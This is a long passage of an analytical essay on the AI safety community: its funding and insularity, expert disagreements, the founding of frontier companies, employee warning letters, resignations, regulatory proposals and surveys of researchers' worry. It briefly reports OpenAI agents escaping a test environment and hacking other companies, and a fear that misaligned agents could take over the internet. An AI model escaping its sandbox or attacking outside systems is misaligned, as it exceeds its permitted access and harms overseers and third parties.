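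Insularity can make research worse. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which a model appears to deceive its overseers, with studies from 50 years ago of language in apes. People who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the animals did, and people who fear rogue AI may be making the same mistake with models.

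Members also have close personal and financial ties. Dovetail, a small research group, found it easier to take on people its founder already knew, because he had to vet strangers. METR, whose time horizons underlie many forecasts about AI, began as a project of Christiano's research centre and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Because of these ties, agreement among METR, its donors and the forecasters who use its graph is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers would be. The ties don't make METR's measurements wrong, and Fithian and others have reanalysed its data.

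Researchers made similar complaints in 2026. In *Studying People to Study AI*, experts said that people in AI safety and AI ethics had trouble finding one another. They welcomed conferences that include both, but one said these meetings still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought AI safety had not yet learned to treat studies of human beings as a necessary part of testing a system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and may become a monoculture. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check them.

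Safety researchers have a reasonable excuse for posting work before peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Ordinary machine-learning researchers also post their papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Universities share the blame for the split between academia and safety research. Krueger recalled that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so people who wanted to study it had to find money and readers elsewhere.

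The separation is also shrinking. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, once felt the kind of suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but she now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. By 2023, Stanford's computer science department was planning an alignment class taught by a regular instructor rather than by students and outside experts. Edwards still thought climate change was the greater threat, but because of ChatGPT he had come to believe that universities should make room for AI safety.

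### How far the experts agree

The community does not seem to have produced uniform opinions, even among its leading members. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 experts, who disagreed on basic questions.

| Question | One view | The opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
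| Could a misaligned AI take over, as the usual story has it? | 7 accepted this to some degree | 2 disagreed |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 thought it likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
| Is it wise to campaign for a pause? | 1 in favour | 3 against |

The numbers do not add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview. Nine of the experts thought their own side had relied too much on abstract arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Five thought the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, in which concern about safety had played some part, was probably a bad thing. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, said that the community had "quite possibly" done the world harm.

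The interviews are weaker as a defence against Ahmed and colleagues. The interviewer looked for people with different opinions, so the sample probably exaggerates how much members disagree. Nobody from MIRI was available. Everyone who took part already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could be an existential risk, the belief that critics say the community passes on without enough scrutiny. Eight of the 17 participants agreed with the critics that AI safety was too insular.

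Four also thought members deferred too much to a few leaders, and one of them, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that some members liked being separate because it kept out people they considered stupid. Richard Ngo objected to how much the community sought money and influence, and to its recruiting of high-school students. These experts describe much the same habits that Ahmed and colleagues do, though a group whose experts criticise it in public is not a cult.

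### Which came first, the money or the worry

Many early members believed in the danger before anyone paid them to work on it. Legg wrote his thesis, and Krueger joined a deep-learning group, years before Open Philanthropy took up the subject. Christiano and Steinhardt were discussing it on LessWrong in 2011. Some of Edwards's students were already worried in 2018, four years before Mukobi started his club. In these cases, donors found people who were already worried and enabled them to work on the problem for a living.

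Most people in the field arrived later, when they could hear the argument for worrying about AI, find a student club and see the prospect of a job all in the same month. For them, the order of these events is very weak evidence of what made them worry. Mukobi mentions two causes, the effective altruism club and the progress he saw in AI, and it would be hard for him to say how much each contributed.

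The way programmes choose people suggests that the expensive ones mainly help those who are already convinced to become researchers. ARENA, for example, looks for applicants who already intend to work on safety. Its participants were fairly sure of their choice when they arrived and surer five weeks later. If money changes anyone's mind, it probably does so in cheaper reading groups with free books and tea, where students like Mukobi first take the idea seriously. Few people have measured what happens in these groups, and students who drop out early seldom fill in surveys.

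MATS could run a fair test of the later steps by comparing its fellows with people from its summer waiting list. Its mentors thought the 63 people on that list were good enough to rank, and some of them will not have received a place. If those people are nearly as likely as the fellows to be working on AI safety in 2029, the fellowship will have made little difference to who joins the field.

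## Worried researchers inside the AI companies

Many people who finish the safety courses and fellowships take jobs at frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. This puzzles outsiders, because anyone who thinks a technology could kill everybody has an obvious reason not to help build it. The usual answer is that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly for the same reason.

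### How the companies began

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer, at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, with the stated aim to "solve intelligence". Legg thought nobody could make an intelligent machine safe before knowing what it would look like, which gave a worried person a reason to build one. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military use. Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders kept asking for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021.

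Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he told Elon Musk by email that he saw almost no chance of stopping people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email became public years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) That December the two men launched OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and others. They made it a non-profit, which they said would leave it "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead.

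Large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and in 2025 it removed that limit.

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. They included his sister Daniela; Chris Olah; Jack Clark, who had written about the boat that never finished its race; and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had found the scaling laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what builders and governments do and is not fixed, so one careful company can lower it for the whole industry. Other companies can copy its published safety methods and may have to match its practices to hire the same people. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks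 them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

There is some evidence that Anthropic's example influenced other AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But the British government had also been pressing companies for such policies, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

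People who distrusted the existing AI companies kept starting new ones. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders thought they could develop it more responsibly than OpenAI. In June 2024 Sutskever, who had just left OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence. All of them gave safety as a reason, and each new company added a competitor to the race.

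### Reasons to join, and reasons not to

A researcher who is convinced that several companies will build very powerful AI whatever she does has a reason to work at one of them. The job would otherwise go to someone who worries less, and by taking it she may find a dangerous flaw in time or win an argument about whether to release a model. Open Philanthropy hoped for this kind of influence when it paid to train students, according to *The Washington Post*.

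Safety researchers also need strong models to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in complicated ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". For years, most of the people who could examine the best models in detail worked for the companies that made them, which gave safety researchers a reason to join. That reason would weaken if companies let outsiders examine their models as freely as employees can, as Amodei now proposes.

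The main objection is that careful people speed up the race too. Amodei says that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but admits that it "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes others to pursue it, and that its safety standards are far too low to make up for this. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still set a good example. If so, Anthropic could give up the lead and keep much of its influence.

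In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. People who favour joining AI companies can argue that one company's restraint changes little, so a careful company may as well compete. Critics can reply that Anthropic did eventually compete and was leading the race by 2026.

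Joining also gives worried people a financial stake in the technology. Frontier companies pay staff partly in shares that become the employee's own after a set period. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic employed many people whom Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, called "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". A stake that large can lead even an honest researcher to overrate the arguments for continuing.

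In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They also had other motives, including loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself, so nobody can say how much the money mattered. The board had the legal power to remove him, but in practice it could not do so against the wishes of nearly all the staff.

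### The departures from OpenAI and the letter of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the work on human preferences. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike wrote on X that his group had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

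Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, though he reckoned the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the website Vox revealed the terms in May, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI dropped them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In August he estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left.

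On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked at OpenAI or had done so, and the other two had DeepMind connections. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories named human extinction among the possible dangers and wrote that laws protecting whistleblowers were inadequate, because they mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They wanted companies to:

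1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening people's shares to enforce them;
2. let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. allow current and former employees to criticise them in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

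The signatories wanted outsiders to hear about dangers from the only people who could see them, and nothing they asked for would have slowed the technology down.

### Twenty-five interviews

Employees who resign or sign letters may not be typical. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports longer, anonymous conversations with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They discussed AI that does AI research, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on. Krueger is the same David Krueger who had argued with Bengio in Montreal.

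Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight at conference workshops on subjects such as AI that writes code. The other ten came through personal contacts, including some from the MATS fellowship, and recommendations from earlier participants. The interviewers had asked those participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were at universities. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes.

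Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner or grow worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, though many doubted that progress would be explosive, often because they expected computing power to run short.

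The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many agree. Most of the people invited had already written about the subject, worked on something close to it or knew somebody who had, so the result doesn't show that four-fifths of AI researchers share the fear. Field also worked out the themes without a second reader to check them, and used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions into categories.

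The clearest division was between companies and universities. All the participants at frontier companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their bosses encouraged these discussions. Most of them saw a fairly clear path to automated research. More of the academics expected major obstacles, and one doctoral student said that raising such ideas at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

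Participants disagreed about the cause of this division. Some company researchers said it came from experience, because they had seen several confident predictions about what AI could not do turn out false. Others noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to impress investors, while academics have to satisfy reviewers who reward criticism. All of these explanations could be true, and 25 interviews cannot show how much each contributed.

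In this small sample, researchers' workplaces were a better guide to their views than their seniority. The academics were the less worried group, though six of the nine were doctoral students or had recently finished a doctorate. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while a doctoral student doubted that current language models could have a truly groundbreaking idea.

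The interviews also help explain why employees might need to speak out. Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One complained that the more precisely people define a limit, the less it has to do with the danger they are worried about. Almost all participants favoured requiring companies to disclose more.

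### *Pacing the Frontier*

Several events in 2026 made employees more anxious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists Anthropic's announcement in April that an unreleased model had found security flaws nobody had noticed for nearly two decades, and OpenAI's admission in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. In June, Anthropic also called for a way to pause development worldwide and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

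On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that people might need more time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

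The workers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary", and the statement does not define when that would be. It contains no deadline, limit on training, or promise from the companies. Its wording is milder than that of the 2023 pause letter, and unlike that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, it does not use the word "extinction".

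An early count showed 1,171 signatories, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 by the next day. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on 2 August, including Sutskever's. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the first day, nearly a quarter of the signatories had withheld their names (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

The named signatories included Amodei, Olah and Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Kaplan, Clark and Leike also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who had helped to start the Berkeley centre and now led safety work at Google. Junior staff were therefore not defying their bosses by signing, and Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The companies' support made signing less risky for employees, so the number of signatures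 is a poorer measure of how many would have spoken out against their employer's wishes.

Seventy-six people added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody would leave on their own. Matthew Rahtz, who had feared in 2017 that ridicule would keep talented people away from safety research, was now an engineer at Google. He wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing what models can do. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that new models were arriving too quickly for safety work to keep up.

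Others signed for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Laura Weidinger, a scientist at Google, wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Edward Hughes, who had moved to a smaller company called Inherent, thought people needed time to learn how they would use AI together in large numbers.

Schulman's reason best fits the request. He wanted everyone in the industry to know that the others also saw a possible need to coordinate. He added that companies should start designing the necessary arrangements without waiting for the government.

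His reason matters because the game the companies are playing depends on what they want. Both Axios and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rival does. That description fits only if a company would rather win the race than have both sides slow down. If its leaders fear what they would build if they were ahead, they rank the outcomes differently. The table ranks the outcomes for one company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

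| What happens | A company that mainly wants to win | A company that also fears its own lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Only the rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both companies race | 2 | 2 |
| Only this company slows down | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, racing is always the better choice, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Companies like this will slow down only if someone can punish them for racing. In the right-hand column, a company does best by doing whatever its rival does, so two such companies could both slow down without any punishment if each could check on the other. Martin writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, which sounds more like the right-hand column. If so, tools for checking could achieve a good deal on their own.

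### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in the press.

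Coxon also explained why such people kept building. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build advanced AI first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and did not think a private company should make it. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

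Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. By the day after the announcement, it had been viewed more than 115 million times. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He objected to the race itself and expected companies under such pressure to start cutting corners. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

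Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was about as alarmed as Coxon, but he stayed while Coxon left, because that choice depends mostly on what a person thinks would happen without them.

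Coxon was not alone in thinking that the companies were moving too fast. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company's alignment and monitoring were good enough to justify going at full speed for much longer.

### Amodei's two proposals

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the September essay, in which he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

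Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as an employee, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said he wanted to gain perhaps a year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability, not to halt training.

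On 30 November Amodei followed it with an outline for a law. Large developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept permanent evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before each further step.

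Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on better ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison.

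Some arithmetic supports Häggström. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI was improving itself. The 14-day waits in Anthropic's voluntary version would add at most 84 days in total, far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says he needs. The actual gain would probably be smaller in both cases, because researchers could continue with older models while they waited.

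### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, responded to each essay. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In November he accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford, but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot.

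Alexander replied to Ng that the worry is older than the companies. That is also true of Amodei's worry, since he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years before Anthropic was founded. Altman's warning is weaker evidence because it came only ten months before he launched OpenAI. But this history does not settle whether a particular rule would protect the companies from competition, as Sacks claimed in November.

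That depends on which developers the law covers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier AI, and if lawmakers apply it only to the largest developers, the small companies Sacks mentioned will not have to pay for audits. Lawmakers may extend it further, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

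The right-hand column of the table partly answers the question Sacks asked in September. A company can slow down alone, but doing so may only give the lead to a rival it trusts less. Competitors that agree to hold back a product also risk breaking competition law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objects that countries face the same problem, because China would not pause. Even so, Anthropic could legally have waited 60 days instead of 14.

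The New York politician Alex Bores made almost the opposite accusation. According to Axios, he wrote that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the reverse, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI has been resisting one of the rules that Sacks says large companies want.

Martin reports that AI shares fell after the warnings in the September essay, and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Martin thinks the market's likely reaction gives both companies a strong reason not to slow down.

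In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei but did not accuse him of faking his concern. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Money is probably more likely to affect a worried executive's conclusions about who should build AI than to affect the worry itself. Amodei still writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether.

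## What surveys show about age and worry

Researchers who resign from AI companies or sign public statements are easier to notice than professors who quietly share their fears or doctoral students who think the fears are silly. Finding out whether younger researchers worry more therefore requires asking many researchers of different ages the same questions. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers since 2016, but they have seldom compared the answers about risk by age or career stage, and the few comparisons have produced conflicting results.

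### Ninety-seven interviews

Vael Gates, then at Stanford, came closest to a direct test. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and the other five came through recommendations. Gates explained two arguments to each person and asked whether they were valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence, was that such systems have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

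Gates estimated each person's age by assuming that people finish their first degree at 22. The median estimate was 30, and the estimates ranged from 19 to 56. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed found that age made little difference to the answers. Researchers who rejected the arguments were perhaps a couple of years younger than those who accepted them, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

A gap of two years could easily be chance. Of the 95 people who gave an opinion on the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 40 did not. Suppose that ages in both groups had a standard deviation of seven years, which is a guess that fits the range. The standard error of the difference between the two average ages would then be

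7 × √(1/55 + 1/40) ≈ 1.5 years

A two-year gap is about 1.4 times this figure, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in six.

The results for citations were similar. Gates looked up each researcher's h-index, which is 8 for someone with eight papers that have each been cited at least eight times. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower h-index on average than those who accepted them. Researchers who expected advanced AI sooner tended to have a higher one, but the error bars overlapped. The clearest link was with university rank. Among 67 academics, those at better-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to both arguments. The correlation was −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it is negative because the best university has rank 1. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about once in 500 tries, but Gates and Shermohammed checked dozens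 of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of checks.

Senior people were also more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment, and people who had heard of them were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. This may be one reason the older researchers in the sample were no less sympathetic than the younger ones.

Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment, so they had not picked up the idea from a student club or a fellowship, at least not under that name. But they had just heard it from an interviewer who took it seriously, and some may have agreed out of politeness. When Gates wrote to participants five or six months later, 51% of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers therefore reflect how researchers react to an argument as well as what they thought beforehand.

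The interviews are also a poor guide to the views of the oldest researchers. The sample included 38 doctoral students, ten assistant professors and eight postdocs, but only two associate professors and three full professors. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories and could see who had given them, and nobody systematically checked the results.

A group of Harvard students surveyed 326 undergraduates in 2024. About 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a claim worded much like the 2023 statement that Krueger had suggested. Students who had taken a class on AI agreed more often than those who had not. This counts against the idea that only people who don't understand the technology fear it, though the class may not have caused the difference, because students who already think AI will be important are more likely to take one.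 Because undergraduates are nearly all about the same age, the survey cannot show whether an older group would worry less.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues there surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 they included more publication venues. They kept most questions the same so that they could compare the answers.

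| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with an even chance of machines that beat people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the third survey. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals the year before. They offered each person $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random subset of the sample. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and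 more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Across the whole sample, 38% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

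Worry changed surprisingly little between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them and researchers came to expect human-level machines much sooner. The average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to two more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. Rapid progress may have alarmed some researchers, including Bengio, but the typical researcher seems to have come to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

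The exact percentages are not very reliable. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the wording must have affected the answers, perhaps because a specific scenario is easier to imagine.

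Wording affected the dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave the same odds for 2116. The paper also cites a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower after they saw the odds of other rare events. The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that most researchers do not rule out extinction, but weaker evidence that they would put the risk at 5% rather than 1%.

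### Career stage in the 2022 and 2023 data

Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field on the dates that researchers expected. Their paper does not break down the answers about extinction by experience, but it does compare them by sector and region. The median was 5% in both academia and industry. It was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those from Europe and North America.

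An appendix on who replied contains a more useful check. The survey team looked up public information about 369 respondents, including the year each started a doctorate, and compared it with their views on when human-level machines would arrive and how well things would turn out. Most factors made little difference. The team mentions two exceptions. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people educated in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than others. The team gives no separate figure for the year of the doctorate, so a modest difference between generations could still exist, but they would probably have mentioned a very large one.

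The best evidence that younger researchers worry more comes from the 2022 survey. Gates compared the interviews with someone else's online analysis of that survey's data, and noted that people early in their careers seemed more concerned on three questions: extinction from AI, extinction because people cannot control AI, and support for safety research. The strength of this pattern varied by question. The same data suggested that people in industry worried more than academics, a difference that did not appear in the medians a year later.

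The difference by career stage comes from small samples. In 2022, 149 researchers answered the first extinction question and 162 answered the second. If 149 people divide evenly into a junior and a senior half, and about half of each group is worried, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 8 percentage points. The worried share would have to be about 16 points higher among juniors before chance became an unlikely explanation. Three results in the same direction are more persuasive than one, but they may not be independent, because some people may have answered more than one of the questions.

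In one respect, the 2023 survey is already a survey of younger researchers. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the area of AI in which they had worked longest. The median time in that area was five years, so half had started in it in about 2018 or later. Some had surely worked on other things before, but the survey's 5% median largely reflects the views of people who came to their subject after deep learning had become dominant.

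Prominent researchers were also less likely to reply: those with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate. If junior researchers worry more, this would make the survey's overall figures for worry somewhat too high. Gates's interviews suggest the figures would instead be too low, because the interviewees with more citations were, if anything, more sympathetic to the arguments about AI risk.

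How much people had thought about the subject mattered more than any of these measures of seniority. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Another table in the paper shows a much larger gap, but it must contain a mistake. It shows 71% of the first group giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while the next table gives the same group a median of only 5% on the same question. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

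### Language researchers and Field's experts

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues ran a smaller survey of specialists in language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT. It asked about catastrophe without asking for a probability, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder. Women agreed more often than men. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts finding that women expected fewer extreme outcomes, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, and someone can consider a catastrophe plausible without considering it likely.

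Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in a study published in 2025. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found that the experts fell roughly into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas like it.

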